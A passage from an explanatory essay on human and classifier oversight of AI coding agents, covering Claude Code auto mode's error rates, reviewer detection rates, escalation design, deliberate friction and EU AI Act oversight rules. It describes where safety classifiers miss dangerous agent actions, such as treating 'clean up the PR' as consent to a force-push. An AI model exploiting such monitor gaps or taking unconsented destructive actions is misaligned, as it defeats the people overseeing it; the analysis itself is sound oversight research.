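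A second reviewer helps most when each reviewer is fairly good. If their misses are unrelated, two people who each catch 60% of dangerous actions will together catch 84%. Two who each catch 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, will together catch 25%. In practice their misses will overlap, so the gain will be smaller. If either can refuse an action, false alarms will also increase. A team with two poor reviewers might do better to have the second person improve what the prompts show.

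### Letting a classifier decide first

In Claude Code's auto mode, people don't review most actions. The software automatically allows edits inside the project folder and actions on a fixed list, such as searching files. A classifier decides whether to allow the rest. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The software asks a person to decide only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, although the agent can ask for help sooner.

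Anthropic's published error rates allow a rough estimate of how many actions this would block. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones would block 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. Someone who reviewed only the blocked actions would have about 483 to check instead of 100,000, and about one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000. The other 17 dangerous actions would run without anyone seeing them.

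Giving people the final decision on blocked actions could undo most of the benefit of blocking them. Anthropic's testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If their answers had overruled the classifier, only 137 of the 1,053 commands would have stayed blocked, or 13% instead of 89%. A warning that the classifier had blocked the command might have made them more careful, but the experiment didn't test this. For a few categories, such as sending secrets outside the company, Anthropic doesn't let users approve the action in auto mode, so they have to leave the mode or run the command themselves.

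People may be more useful for answering a narrower question, which is whether they agreed to an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as consent to a force-push, which can overwrite earlier work on the shared server, although the user had not mentioned overwriting anything. The user would need little expertise to answer the prompt "Overwrite the earlier version on the shared server?", because they know what they meant.

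The classifier's miss rate varies with the test. It missed 11% of the commands shown to the testers and 17% of 52 real cases. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, insert synthetic attacks into records of coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a much worse result, second-hand, from a stress test of 128 scenarios with requests that varied in how specific they were. Auto mode reportedly let through 115 of 142 actions that it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). If those counts are right, it blocked dangerous and acceptable actions at about the same rate, so its d′ was close to zero on these cases. Some of the actions never reached the classifier, but it also performed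 badly on the ones that did. The test used an older model, and another AI model did much of the labelling.

The cases differed too much for these figures to give a general miss rate. But they suggest that an employer should test a classifier on the kinds of requests its own staff make, including vague ones, before relying on it to choose which actions people review.

Randomly checking the actions a classifier allows would rarely catch the dangerous actions it missed. In the example above, the classifier allowed about 99,500 actions, 17 of which were dangerous. Reviewing a random 1% of the allowed actions would take more than eight hours and have about a 16% chance of including at least one of the 17.

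### Asking less when people are busy

A person who can review 12 actions in a quiet hour may manage only three during a meeting. Most systems choose which actions to escalate based on risk, without accounting for how busy the reviewer is. Conklin and colleagues propose a design for submarines that accounts for both.

In one example, a submarine technician operates the combat system and also monitors security alerts from nearly a thousand networked devices. Some alerts are serious, but others concern outdated printer software or faults that the crew can't fix at sea. The design estimates how busy the technician is without attaching sensors to anyone, using data that the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and how often it has changed course.

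The software then chooses how much of the technician's attention to use. It can handle an alert itself and keep a record, have the technician check the riskiest step or review the AI's full reasoning, or pass the case to experts on shore if the submarine can communicate. It holds back low-value alerts when the technician is busy and lowers the threshold for review when outside connections make an attack more likely.

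A similar system for developers might hold routine questions until the end of a meeting and interrupt only for urgent ones. But if the system handles more by itself when people are busy, they could learn to accept whatever it decides. Conklin and colleagues would therefore keep a record of everything the software handled and sometimes require a person to review a case it could have handled alone, to keep people in practice. They describe their main claim, that data about people's surroundings can predict how well they review, as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

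### Deliberate friction or fewer prompts

Mitchell and colleagues argue that some review should be harder, because people make routine decisions quickly and don't easily switch to careful thinking mid-task. They propose deliberate friction, meaning steps that make a person think before approving. A reviewer might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose between several options instead of accepting or rejecting one. Before a high-stakes approval, the software might display the question "What assumption does this approval rest on?"

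They also want employers to change the job. Reviewers would rotate between tasks, sometimes working without AI to keep their skills, and several people would share long or high-stakes reviews. Employers would not let anyone approve an action if that person benefits from its approval, and they would drop targets that reward the amount of output. Mitchell and colleagues point out that rotation and separate reviewers can work even when a tired person doesn't realise their judgement is getting worse.

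One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people only have to judge the results a search engine returns, but they have to authorise an agent's actions as a plan unfolds. Another objection is that better explanations would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but argue that explanations require the attention people lack and can increase unwarranted trust. The Magentic-UI experiment gives this reply some support, because a clearer summary made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

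Anthropic argues for fewer prompts. Manual approval requires developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Developers who find this intolerable can turn the checks off, and a quarter of interactive sessions already begin with them off. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permissions altogether. Adding friction to every prompt could lead more people to bypass permissions, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

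Anthropic also reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more sets of code changes, but those who chose auto mode may already have been more productive. If auto mode did cause the increase, it would also leave people with more finished work to check.

Both sides have evidence that the usual approval prompt works badly, but neither has tested deliberate friction on agent actions. Friction seems practical only when prompts are few. A question that takes a minute to answer would add 36 minutes of work per hour for a developer who gets 36 prompts an hour, but only three minutes for one who gets three.

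The two proposals therefore overlap. Mitchell and colleagues would also let agents do some things without approval, so that people can concentrate on decisions that need human judgement. Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An employer could combine the proposals by letting a classifier handle the routine actions and adding friction to the few that remain.

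A harder disagreement is about how being seldom asked to review actions affects people. Mitchell and colleagues expect them to lose the skill and the habit of checking. Anthropic's experiment compared people with a classifier during single sessions, so it can't show whether people get worse over months of using auto mode.

Separate reviewers have less reason than the developer to approve an action just to get a task finished, and reviewing is their main job. But they don't know what the developer meant by an instruction like "clean up the PR", and finding out takes time. It may work better to ask the developer what they intended and ask a separate reviewer whether the action is safe.

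### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
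- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk AI system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither provision sets a limit on reviews per hour or a minimum detection rate. Under Article 14, oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which allows most of the designs above. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

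These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Legal 500's November note, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), advises companies not to count on a further extension.

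The high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that edits a payment program usually would not.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, so an employer could meet the requirement on automation bias and still have reviewers who approve almost everything.

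Singapore's guidance for AI agents is more specific about when to ask a person. It tells organisations to define checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Someone still has to decide what counts as high-stakes or unusual.

Some developers and policy experts now favour graduated autonomy, in which an agent needs fewer approvals as it proves reliable. Proving reliability takes a long time when failures are rare. If reviewers find no dangerous action among n typical ones, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate of dangerous actions is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would have to review about 30,000 actions and find none dangerous, which would take 250 hours at 30 seconds each. The result holds only if the reviewers would have noticed a dangerous action, and a new version of the agent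 may behave differently.
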